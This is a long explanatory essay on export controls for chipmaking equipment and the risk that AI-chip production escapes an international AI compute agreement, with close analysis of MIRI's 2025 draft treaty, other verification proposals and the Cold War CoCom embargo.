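# Export controls on chipmaking equipment and the risk of production moving outside an AI compute agreement

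## Chipmaking machines, export controls and AI compute agreements

Chipmaking equipment, which official texts call semiconductor manufacturing equipment (SME), is the machinery that prints, etches, coats, cleans and inspects silicon wafers, the thin discs on which computer chips are made. A factory that makes chips on wafers is called a fab. The most advanced fabs depend on a few kinds of machine from a few companies, most of them Dutch, Japanese or American. Governments use this dependence by requiring companies to get permission before selling the machines abroad. The United States has used such export controls since 2019 to hold back China's chip industry, and the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls in 2023.

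Some researchers also want to use the same dependence to support an AI compute agreement, an international agreement that limits or monitors AI development by controlling AI chips and their production. Training and running the largest AI models takes many thousands of specialised chips. In *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the think tank CNAS, Egan (2025) argues that algorithms and know-how are hard to contain, but that computing hardware is physical and has a narrow, specialised supply chain. Egan is concerned with American leadership in AI, not a treaty, but the argument also applies to a compute agreement.

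An agreement binds only its members, the states that accept it (called Parties in treaty texts). A non-member with a working fab could keep making AI chips that nobody counts. Whether a non-member could get a working fab depends mostly on its access to chipmaking machines.

### From wafer to server

An AI chip begins as a blank wafer, usually 300 millimetres across. A deposition machine lays a very thin film over it, and a coater spreads a light-sensitive liquid on top. A lithography machine, called a scanner, then projects the pattern for one layer of the circuit onto this coating from a plate called a mask. A developer washes away part of the coating, an etching machine cuts the exposed pattern into the film below, and other machines clean the wafer and look for defects. The fab repeats this cycle dozens of times, lining up each layer with the last to within a few nanometres (millionths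 of a millimetre). The whole process takes months.

Lithography is the tightest bottleneck in chipmaking equipment. The finest patterns require EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines. The older method, immersion DUV lithography, sends deep ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres through a film of water. ASML dominates that market too, with Nikon of Japan a distant second. Fabs can make advanced chips with immersion machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this costs more and lowers the yield, the share of chips that work.

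The other steps usually have two or three strong suppliers each. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan lead in deposition and etching, and KLA, also American, leads in inspection. The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor equipment*, an unsigned online guide, estimates that these four companies and ASML together hold roughly 70 to 75% of the market for wafer equipment. Some lesser-known types of equipment have nearly as few suppliers as EUV machines. The guide puts Tokyo Electron's share of coaters and developers at 91% and describes Lasertec, another Japanese company, as having a near-monopoly on equipment for inspecting EUV masks.

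Sales of chipmaking equipment reached $136.2 billion in 2025, up 13% from 2024, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, and ASML took $27.5 billion of it. Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* gives a slightly lower 2025 figure of $129 billion for wafer fab equipment and forecasts about $162 billion for 2026. Revenue is a poor guide to leverage, though. ASML earns about a fifth of the total, but it is the only company that sells EUV scanners. To a lesser degree, revenue also understates the leverage of other suppliers, because a fab that lacks any one kind of machine can't run a production line.

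TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's leading AI processors, including the ones Nvidia designs. Outside China, only Samsung and Intel run fabs close to that level. A processor is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside it and feeds it data. Three companies dominate the supply of HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory stacks into one unit, and TSMC also leads in this work. Finally, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta, both Taiwanese, build the units into servers. This end of the chain is less concentrated because many companies can assemble a server, so a government that tried to control AI at that step would have to monitor far more companies.

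No single country contains the whole chip supply chain. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the consulting firm Accenture that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer. A government can require a licence at each crossing, but different governments control different crossings.

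### How an export control works: one imaginary sale

Suppose a company in a country friendly to the United States has built an immersion DUV scanner and wants to sell it for $60 million to a fab in a country under a US arms embargo. (US regulations put such countries, including China, in "Country Group D:5".) The buyer says it will make simple chips for cars. The scanner contains $9 million worth of export-controlled US components and some ordinary controller chips from a fab in Taiwan.

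The seller first checks its own government's control list, which describes goods by technical thresholds. For a scanner, these include the wavelength of its light and how precisely it lines up one layer with the next. If the machine meets the thresholds, the seller needs a licence, and officials consider where the machine is going, who will use it and for what. They may decide each case on its merits or apply a presumption of denial, refusing unless the applicant shows a reason to grant the licence. According to CSIS, this presumption turns the licence requirement into a ban in practice.

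In most legal systems, a licence from the home government would be enough, but here the seller must also find out whether the United States claims authority over a machine that never enters the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, is in charge, and its *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets out the tests.

One test is the minimum share of US content. A foreign-made product generally falls under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries, such as Iran. These parts make up 9/60, or 15%, of the imaginary scanner's value, so it does not fall under US rules by this test unless the buyer is in one of those countries.

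But the 25% allowance drops to zero for a list of advanced machines bound for embargoed countries if the machine contains a US-origin chip of a listed kind. It also drops to zero for certain immersion scanners intended for advanced chip production, unless the country that first exported them has put the same machine on its own control list. This exception gives allies a reason to adopt their own controls, because the zero allowance then does not apply to those scanners.

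A broader test is the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims control over goods made abroad if US technology, software or components went into making them. In the version for chipmaking equipment, the chips inside a machine can bring it under the rule. The Taiwanese fab that made the controller chips used American machines, so the chips count as products of US technology. A $60 million scanner on the list therefore falls under US control if it contains even one of these chips, worth a few dollars each, and the seller knows that it is going to an embargoed country. BIS gave the rule this form in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024). CSIS reads the rule as treating effectively every chip on earth as American for this purpose. The rule also has exclusions, and the example assumes that none applies.

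So the seller needs a US licence as well. American officials then consider who will use the scanner. The United States keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that sellers may not ship to without permission. The buyer is not on it, but say a listed company owns 60% of the buyer. In September 2025 BIS wrote a rule that would extend the restrictions to any firm at least half owned by listed companies. It suspended the rule within weeks, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) keeps it on hold until January 10, 2027. Until then, a subsidiary with its own name counts as a separate customer under the Entity List. The scanner needs a licence anyway because of its type and destination, but for a vacuum pump or valve that is on no control list, the buyer's status could determine whether the seller needs one.

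The controls also depend on how the machine will be used. BIS's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a seller to get a licence for any item under US jurisdiction, listed or not, if it knows the item will help make chips at a plant that does advanced production in an embargoed country. ("Advanced" originally meant, for processors, the 16-nanometre generation or better; BIS has since revised the definition twice.) A buyer's claim that it will make car chips does not exempt the seller. For chipmaking equipment, the requirement applies even when the seller does not know whether the plant makes advanced chips. Applications usually face a presumption of denial. There is a presumption of approval instead if the plant's owner has its headquarters in the United States or a trusted partner country, provided that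 no company from an embargoed country owns a majority of it.

A scanner that was licensed and installed when licences were easier to get still depends on its maker for spare parts, software and visits from engineers. Each of these is a further point of control. Many machines run on software keys that expire, and a key needs the same permission as the machine it unlocks. If the buyer is added to the Entity List three years after the sale, the next key needs a new licence even though the first one did not.

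The United States also controls what its citizens and companies do abroad, including the work of engineers. Under *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, a section of the continuously updated online US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), an American needs a licence to install or repair equipment at an advanced fab that belongs to a company from an embargoed country, even if the equipment has no US content. A large exclusion means that Americans who work for a company headquartered in the United States or a trusted partner country do not personally need the licence, as long as no company from an embargoed country holds a majority of their employer. An American who freelances for a reseller based anywhere else still needs one.

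The buyer may need a new licence to sell the scanner to another fab in the same country (a transfer) or send it to a third country (a re-export). Diversion occurs when a lawfully exported item reaches a forbidden user or is put to a forbidden use. Governments worry about diversion enough to restrict trade with third countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 and requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion.

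Most of the legal powers behind these controls are American. CSIS finds that US allies can add chipmaking equipment to their own control lists, but that none has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that those it surveyed control services only where weapons of mass destruction are involved. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the usual multilateral forum, includes Russia and adds items by consensus, which can take up to three years. Since 2020, China has given itself many of the same powers as the United States, including some that reach beyond its borders. An agreement that included both countries would start with more legal reach than the United States and its allies have on their own. If China stayed out, the members would have to police the country best placed to build its own supply chain.

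### What an AI compute agreement would do

No AI compute agreement exists, but there are proposals, including one full draft from 2025 with a clause on chipmaking equipment, and there is research on how members could check each other's conduct.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) covers three things that governments might want to verify: where the AI chips are, whether anyone is using known chips for a training run above an agreed size, and whether a model that a country submits for testing is the one it actually uses. The second depends heavily on the first. Even an inspector who has accounted for every hour of every declared chip can't rule out an oversized training run if there are undeclared chips elsewhere.

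Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips is more reliable than searching for covert data centres, which may be hard to find. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, so even a site with 5,000 chips might matter. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow enough to monitor. Inspectors would count chips either in declared data centres or as they leave the fab, then track them with cameras, visits or location devices on the chips. The proposals cover production as well as data centres because a count at the fab gives the total that all later counts should add up to.

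A hidden fab is also a greater problem than a hidden stock of chips because it stays useful for longer. An AI chip falls behind in a few years, as newer generations do far more work for the same electricity, while a fab can keep producing for many. In a hypothetical case, a state that hides 100,000 chips when an agreement begins would still have only those ageing chips ten years later. If it instead hid a fab that makes 100,000 chips a year, it would have a million by then, and could improve the design along the way. An agreement could perhaps remain effective despite the hidden stock, but that would be much harder with a hidden fab.

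Chips become obsolete only relative to the frontier, and an agreement might hold the frontier still. Egan reports that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a task that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 12,500 in two years and fewer than 2,000 in four. Old chips would then become more dangerous with time, and so would the output of a small, inefficient fab. An agreement that also slowed research on algorithms would slow this trend, but it seems unwise to count on that. The case for monitoring fabs therefore does not rest only on chips becoming obsolete, and the size of fab that is safe to ignore shrinks every year.

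*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten verification methods, but members could use only five of them to find a fab that belongs to a state outside the agreement. Inspections of data centres, chip plants and AI developers need the consent of the suspected state, and chips that report their own location or use need the cooperation of their maker. A non-member with its own fab would offer neither. The five methods a government can use on its own are satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, patterns of electricity use, customs records and financial intelligence. The paper also lists ways to evade each one, and a state can evade customs records by making the chips locally.

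When a non-member starts production, the easiest paper trail for finding hidden AI hardware disappears, leaving the records of chipmaking machines shipped in. Detecting a fab would not be enough to stop it, but a fab is probably harder to hide than a data centre because it needs a very large clean building, steady deliveries of unusual chemicals and hundreds of machines whose makers know where they sent them.

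Diplomacy between the United States and China is still far from limits on chips, let alone on fabs. The two countries agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September they announced a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). By November 11 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

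### Four ways for production to leave control

Chip production outside an AI compute agreement would sink the agreement only if four conditions all held. First, a non-member would have to get machines good enough to make AI chips, either alone or through a non-treaty consortium, a group of states or firms that jointly build or run chip production under a non-member's jurisdiction. Second, it would have to keep the machines running for years. Third, its output would have to be large enough to matter against whatever limits the members observe. Fourth, the members would have to either fail to notice in time or notice and be unable to stop it. If a few machines were diverted and then sat idle for lack of parts, export controls would have failed, but that failure would not sink the agreement.

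There are four main routes by which the capacity could move. They can combine, and a determined state would probably try more than one.

The simplest route is resale. A permitted fab buys a machine that later ends up elsewhere, perhaps after a bankruptcy or through a used-equipment dealer. The law covers this, as the imaginary sale showed, but enforcement depends on someone noticing. That will probably be the manufacturer, because the new owner will eventually need its engineers and software keys. In this respect, advanced scanners are easier to control than chips, which work without visits from their maker. Older and simpler machines are harder to control because an owner can more easily keep them running with third-party parts.

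A joint venture abroad can move chip production outside the agreement without theft or deceit. A firm from a member state supplies machines and experienced staff, a non-member supplies land, money and electricity, and the two own the fab together. The American presumption of approval mentioned above depends on where the owner has its headquarters and who holds the majority. As worded, it would still cover a venture based in a friendly country and 49% owned by a Chinese partner. Ownership rules this simple are easy to write and check, but also easy to design around. They also address only part of the risk, since a minority partner's engineers may learn as much on the factory floor as the majority partner's.

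If the law restricts only exports from one country, a company can also supply the forbidden customer from its own plant or subsidiary in another. Japanese chemical makers moved production to subsidiaries in South Korea after Tokyo tightened controls on sales there in 2019, which CSIS notes was legal. The foreign direct product rule is largely a response to such moves, because it applies based on the technology used rather than the country of export. A compute agreement would have this gap from the start if its members had no similar rule.

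The last route is for the non-member to make its own machines. Export controls can restrict this route the least, because no finished machine crosses a border. Components still do, and American rules restrict parts for chipmaking equipment built by companies from embargoed countries. These rules loosen as the effort succeeds, because BIS replaces the presumption of denial with a case-by-case review where an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job as the controlled one. China is the only serious candidate at present, although its equipment makers Naura and AMEC do not sell EUV scanners. Castellano, in *ASML solidifies position as #1 semiconductor equipment company in 2025*, reports that both companies have entered the world's top ten equipment makers for the first time, and attributes this partly to heavy spending on domestic fabs and partly to the limited effect of American sanctions.

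## The equipment clause in a 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen treaty articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that expects catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Their agreement would stop progress towards artificial superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. They concede that the political will for this does not exist, call their numbers best guesses, and leave many details, including the full list of chipmaking equipment, to unwritten annexes. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presents the draft as the group's example of such an agreement, and the draft is specific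 enough to test against a concrete case.

### Who decides, and how much computing counts

The members would form a coalition with a small governing body, the Executive Council, and a staff of experts, the Coalition Technical Body. The Council would start with the United States and China and could admit others later. It would act by consensus, so either country could block any decision. The Technical Body would coordinate inspections, track chips and propose changes to technical definitions. Either Council member could veto its decisions.

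The draft limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in a training run. It bans training new models with more than 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must report the run beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times the upper limit.

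To make secret training harder, the draft also requires any cluster of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years.

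On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the upper limit in less than 12 days, and 10,000 would reach it in about 28 hours. A non-member would therefore not need a fab that rivals TSMC to exceed the members' limit, because a few thousand decent chips would be enough. Passing 10^24 FLOP is not the same as building superintelligence, and the authors set the limit low to leave a margin, but better algorithms shrink that margin. The authors assume that computing needs fall threefold each year, close to the rate Egan reports. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the MIRI Technical Governance Team, to which they belong, suggests that the fall may be far steeper for abilities that some model already has.

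### Article VI, paragraph by paragraph

Under the first paragraph of Article VI, on chip production, the Technical Body coordinates monitoring of fabs and key inputs so that every new AI chip stays under observation until it reaches a declared site. Monitoring begins with fabrication and covers high-bandwidth memory, the processor, testing, packaging and assembly. It applies to plants that could make AI chips as well as those that do. In the commentary, the authors suggest starting with memory plants, processor fabs, the later production steps and inputs such as EUV scanners. They think inspectors could easily tell today's AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

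Under the second paragraph, a plant that inspectors cannot track has to stop making AI chips until the Technical Body is satisfied with the arrangements. This puts the burden on the plant's owner, but the rule works only where a government has agreed to enforce it. Under the third paragraph, when a plant closes or switches to other products, the Technical Body oversees the change and then stops monitoring. A fab that closes may well sell its machines, so the clause's effectiveness would depend heavily on how carefully the inspectors tracked each one.

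The next three paragraphs control sales and transfers.

| Item | Within or between members | To non-members, or to entities outside a member state |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Consensus of the Executive Council, case by case | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips (28 nanometres or better) and the equipment for them | No restriction | Authorisation and tracking, with no presumption either way |

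The rule on equipment applies within a member state as well as between members. Applied Materials would need China's consent to sell an etching machine to an Intel fab in Arizona for making AI chips, and ASML would need American consent to sell a scanner to an AI chip fab in China. The Council is supposed to weigh the risk that someone diverts the machine or that the buyer's country leaves the agreement, but either country could find that risk in almost any sale. Each could therefore freeze the other's capacity to make AI chips at roughly its present size. Some people in both governments might like that, but neither legislature seems likely to accept it today.

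The line between the second and third rows of the table is also quite unclear, because the draft defines AI chipmaking equipment by its use, as equipment that fabricates, tests, assembles or packages AI chips. The same scanner can print both AI chips and phone chips. A member would need permission from both the United States and China to buy scanners for AI chips, but would need no permission to buy identical scanners for phone chips. If it later used the phone-chip scanners to make AI chips, inspectors might well notice, because Article VI also covers potential producers, but the member would already have the machines. An annex could fix this by listing machines according to their capabilities, as national control lists already do.

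Article VI has another gap, which looks like a drafting slip. Its rule is that "no Party" sells or transfers equipment, but the Parties are states, while ASML and Tokyo Electron are companies. The article on training runs also forbids each member to permit violations by "any entity within its jurisdiction", but Article VI has no such wording. It is clearly meant to cover companies, and one extra sentence would fix the omission.

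The last paragraph lets the Executive Council cap the total number of AI chips that members make each year. The cap is meant to allow members to replace ageing chips and grow modestly, while preventing any member from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement. It would probably also raise the price of AI chips, making it more profitable to produce them outside the agreement.

Changes to these rules could be slow. In an emergency, the head of the Technical Body can immediately change the training limits, the 16-chip limit or the boundaries of forbidden research for up to 30 days, but not the equipment list. If someone found a way to make good AI chips with a type of machine not on the list, adding it would require the ordinary procedure, and either Council member could veto the change.

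### Why machines face stricter rules than chips

The authors fear hidden fabs more than hidden chips because a fab stays useful for much longer, and the same reasoning applies to equipment sales. They particularly worry that a country could join, use its membership to build a complete supply chain, and then leave. The draft therefore presumes approval for chip sales between members but not for machine sales, and the risk of withdrawal is one of the two things the Council has to assess.

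The withdrawal clause is meant to address the same danger when a member leaves. A member may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment to Council-approved custodians or permanently disable them. After it leaves, the remaining members may still act against it, by force if necessary, on credible evidence that it is trying to develop superintelligence.

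Scher and colleagues say that these terms go beyond what they could readily find in past treaties, and they admit that holding a departing state to them would be difficult. A government that leaves because it wants to build advanced AI has a strong reason to keep its fabs. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, including kill switches that let the United States and China shut down each other's chip clusters, and chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences. The closest equivalent for chipmaking machines would be for suppliers in the remaining member states to withhold parts, software keys and engineers. That would hurt most countries badly, but it would hurt a country with its own equipment makers much less.

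Taiwan needs special treatment because it is home to TSMC and its legal status is in dispute. The authors suggest an arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the proposal, Taiwan would similarly declare itself bound by the AI agreement's principles and admit inspectors to TSMC's fabs.

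That would settle the inspections but not the supply of machines. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for any sale to an entity outside a member state. If Taiwan were not a member, TSMC would face that presumption each time it ordered a scanner. If Taiwan counted as part of China, as Beijing maintains, TSMC would be inside a member state, but Taipei would almost certainly reject those terms. A real agreement would have to treat Taiwan as a member for the purposes of Article VI, whatever it called the arrangement.

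### Testing the text on a joint venture

Suppose a chip company from a member state owns 30% of a fab in a non-member state. The fab makes AI chips on machines that its majority owner bought before the agreement began. The chip company supplies experienced engineers, an AI chip design and spare parts, but no machines.

Article VI would apply directly to a sale that included even one scanner, and the sale would face a presumption of denial. Without a scanner, the spare parts come closest to falling under the article. A replacement light source for a scanner might count as lithography equipment, but a valve or a seal probably would not. The draft's definition names types of machine and leaves the complete list to an annex. The annex would therefore determine whether members could cut off a foreign fab's supply of parts, which may be their best way to stop a fab that is already running. The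 definition does not mention software updates or repair visits.

The engineers may come under a different article, Article VIII, which restricts certain research, including "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips". It also bars members from assisting research that the Technical Body has classed as prohibited, including by funding, teaching, supervising or supplying controlled tools. The ban covers only research, and a team that runs an established production process is not doing research in the usual sense. But getting a known process to work in a new fab takes months of experiments, which the officials who interpret the article could count as research. If they classed it as "controlled" rather than prohibited, the ban on assistance would still not apply.

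Scher and colleagues considered monitoring chip engineers individually. They count about 900,000 staff at the main hardware companies, of whom perhaps a few thousand are crucial researchers. They suggest that monitoring the companies would be cheaper, since a small group of engineers could hardly build a fab without those companies. That is reasonable for engineers who leave to work on their own, but in this case the company itself is sending them.

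The draft has a similar problem with chip designs. Article VIII restricts the design of better AI chips, so it would probably cover a new design but not an existing one, such as the design of a chip on sale since 2023. Article VI does not cover the transfer of an existing design either, because a design is not a chip or a machine. Yet a proven design could save the venture years of work.

No clause mentions shareholdings. The closest is Article I, which reserves the ownership and operation of potentially dangerous chip production to members and commits them to deny it to everyone else. A government could cite this to stop its company, but one that did not want to intervene could answer that Article I forbids only activities "as described in this Agreement", and that the agreement does not describe minority stakes.

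The other members would still have some options. They could keep the venture's chips out of their markets, because Article V requires the Technical Body to approve every transfer of AI chips that involves a member. An engineer who reported the fab would probably qualify for the draft's whistleblower protections, which include asylum. Any member could also demand an explanation from the company's home government, which would have to acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and answer it within five days. The Council could then call for sanctions if it found a violation. But the Council acts by consensus, so if the company were American or Chinese, its government could block the finding. And members are only "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous activity in non-member states.

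Article XII permits "protective actions", from cyberattacks to air strikes, against any state working towards superintelligence, member or not. It is uncertain whether a fab alone would meet this test. The draft presumes that AI development that breaks the training limits is aimed at superintelligence, but a fab only makes chips, so members would have to infer from the chips what the state meant to do with them.

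So the minority partner could do most of what the majority owner needs without clearly breaking any rule. American law is stricter on several of these points, since it can require licences for parts and for the work of American engineers abroad. Serious negotiators would presumably copy such rules into the annex. The annex would also need a rule on investment and one on existing chip designs.

### What the authors say about states that stay out

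About two weeks after the draft appeared, its drafters' team, the MIRI Technical Governance Team, published *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025), which responds to the objection that states outside the agreement would keep developing superintelligence. The team accepts that the problem is serious, because a single reckless project could cancel out everyone else's restraint. Researchers might move to non-member states, companies there would undercut firms that bear the costs of compliance, and members might secretly send forbidden work abroad. The joint venture described above is a hardware version of that last risk.

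The first part of the answer is to make membership attractive. Members could use the coalition's monitored computing clusters for permitted purposes, and poorer members would get technical help and have part of their monitoring costs covered. The United States and China would pay most of the early costs. These benefits would probably appeal to most countries, which want to use AI and have no prospect of leading in it. They would appeal much less to a government that wanted AI more powerful than the agreement allows.

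Members would ban imports of AI services from states that stayed out, deny those states chips and chipmaking machines, restrict the raw materials and other inputs they need for AI hardware, and impose sanctions if necessary. Some of these measures go beyond the draft. Article VI provides for monitoring "key inputs", but its trade rules cover only chips and equipment, not the chemicals, gases and wafers that a fab uses up every day. A ban on those would be worth adding to the text, because it could stop a working fab fairly quickly if the non-member had no other supplier.

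The team also relies on the duty not to assist, which it says applies to people and organisations wherever they go. Researchers who moved to a non-member state to do forbidden work would risk arrest, and members would pay for safer jobs to keep them at home. But as the joint venture shows, this duty protects much better against the export of AI research than of chipmaking skills.

If all this failed, members would take protective actions, starting with sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or destruction of hardware. The team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world treats states that pursue forbidden weapons. North Korea is an awkward example because it built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. A fab may be an easier target than a weapons programme because it is large, fragile and slow to rebuild, but bombing a civilian factory in a country that has broken no promise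 would be a grave step. A non-member with nuclear weapons or a powerful ally could perhaps assume that nobody would attack its fabs.

The whole answer assumes that China joins. The team writes that if China, the United States and their close allies all joined, it would be "virtually impossible" for any other country to produce state-of-the-art AI hardware. That seems right, because Article VI would then bind China's equipment makers too, and non-members would lose the only emerging alternative to American, Dutch and Japanese machines. However, a larger number of older chips, which are easier to make, would be enough to exceed a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

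If China stayed out, the answer would mostly fail. China has chip fabs, a growing equipment industry and many of the world's best AI researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Neither the draft nor the reply has a plan for a coalition without China, and sanctions or sabotage against a nuclear power of that size would be far more dangerous than against a small state. In their commentary on Article VI, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's emerging domestic supply chain already makes some notable AI chips. The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a 2025 book that makes MIRI's case to the public, has nearly identical commentary without this caveat.

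### How other proposals treat chipmaking equipment

Most other proposals pay less attention to chipmaking equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the measures in eight proposals. Two include export controls on chipmaking equipment: the MIRI draft and a 2025 proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button". Three include fab inspections (the papers by Wasil and colleagues, by Harack and colleagues, and by Scher and Thiergart), and six include tracking chips from production onwards.

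By this count, no proposal combines equipment controls with fab inspections. The count slightly understates what the MIRI draft covers, since the draft requires monitoring at fabs but leaves the methods to an annex. Four of the eight are studies of verification, which have less reason to cover export controls. Of the other four, which propose rules, two include equipment controls. The two that don't, by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, would ban training runs only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI limit. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to reach that threshold. An outside fab would have to be much larger to threaten such an agreement, so leaving equipment uncontrolled is less of a risk, at least until algorithms improve.

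Koopmanschap and Barten think controls on production would work today because the supply chain is so concentrated. They expect controls on fabs to weaken as algorithms improve and smaller, simpler fabs become enough. But they argue that hidden data centres would become impossible to find before hidden fabs did, because a fab is bigger than the data centre it supplies. To prepare, they recommend tracking chipmaking machines as well as chips.

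This is fairly reassuring about secret fabs, but a non-member can build a fab openly and refuse to let inspectors in. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the difficult parts of that case out of their analysis, namely questions of sovereignty and what members should do once they have found a violation.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes treating China in nearly the opposite way. His Secure Chips Agreement would start with the countries that already control the supply chain: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that did not meet the safety standards of a new international agency. Belfield expects that agency to consist of US allies, without China. A state that later met the standards could get chips again.

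Belfield worries about "compute havens", countries that would attract AI developers with lax rules as tax havens attract money. He argues that the producing countries would have no reason to supply a haven that undercut their own security and industries. His proposal also covers "the very advanced equipment" needed to make the chips, but he says little more about it. The proposal's four phases would in turn create a registry of chips, add audits of whoever holds them, build security features into them, and withhold them from states that do not take part. None of the phases deals with chipmaking machines, their parts, or engineers, so a haven that wanted its own fab would face little beyond today's export controls.

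The Secure Chips Agreement would be much easier to start than the MIRI agreement, because a handful of allies that already cooperate on export controls could do it alone. But it would leave out China, the country most likely to produce chips and chipmaking machines independently, and give it even more reason to do so. Belfield acknowledges this incentive, but in 2024 he judged that a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. If he is right, his agreement could work for some time without China. The MIRI agreement would depend less on that forecast, but China would have to sign it from the start.

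Neither proposal requires members to declare the machines they already have. The MIRI draft has a register of chip clusters, which members must update every 90 days, but no register of scanners or etching machines. Inspectors would learn of an old scanner in a warehouse only if someone tried to sell it or installed it in a fab they were watching.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) outlines a scheme that would close this gap. Each member would report the existence, location, technical specifications and serial numbers of its advanced AI chips "and of the machines that make them". Baker wants to show that reliable accounting for AI chips is possible, mostly with methods that have already worked in nuclear arms control. He stresses that the scheme is not a policy recommendation.

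Baker considers three ways of making chips in secret. In the first, a fab declares its machines but under-reports how many chips they make. Inspectors could meter the machines or their power supply, compare the results with the fab's purchases of materials, and check everything that leaves the site. In the second, a declared fab hides extra machines. Inspectors would compare the building with its plans to look for secret rooms, and could put cameras at the few companies that make the machines. In the third, the whole fab is undeclared. Members would rely on satellites and other intelligence, the sales records of equipment and material suppliers, and inspections at short notice. Baker also wants inspectors to be present when owners scrap old machines, so that nobody can report a scanner as destroyed and then sell it.

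Baker's scheme covers only members, and he notes that non-members would have to be cautious, far behind, deterred or otherwise unable to develop dangerous AI. Members could monitor a non-member only through intelligence and the suppliers' records. A register of machines would make those records far more useful. If members knew where every advanced scanner was when the agreement began, a scanner that later went missing would be a warning, possibly years before a foreign fab produced its first chip.

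## The Cold War embargo and the neutral states, 1949 to 1994

For more than forty years, the United States and its allies tried to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom is the closest precedent for an international rule on chipmaking equipment, because it eventually controlled such equipment and several industrial countries stayed outside it. Those countries could make some embargoed goods themselves and re-export others. An AI compute agreement that left out a major power would face a similar problem.

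### A committee without a treaty

*No room for neutrality?* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) traces CoCom's beginnings partly from CoCom's own archives. The United States and the European members of NATO, except Iceland, set it up at meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950. It was secret at first and had no official name. Japan joined soon afterwards, and by 1990 it had 17 members.

CoCom was not based on a treaty. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, calls it a gentlemen's agreement. The members kept three common lists, covering nuclear goods, munitions, and industrial goods with possible military uses. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc applied to its own government. The government could decide alone on less sensitive goods, but for the rest it had to ask the committee for an exception, which any member could block. Each country enforced the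 lists with its own laws, customs officers and police, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored the lists.

Wrubel describes a 1976 case in which an American company, Cyril Bath, wanted to sell the Soviet Union ten metal-forming presses. The US government refused, then changed its mind because the presses were available from France, and sent the case to CoCom. Investigators found that the French had already exported such presses without asking CoCom. CoCom turned down the American sale anyway, because France never admitted to its own exports.

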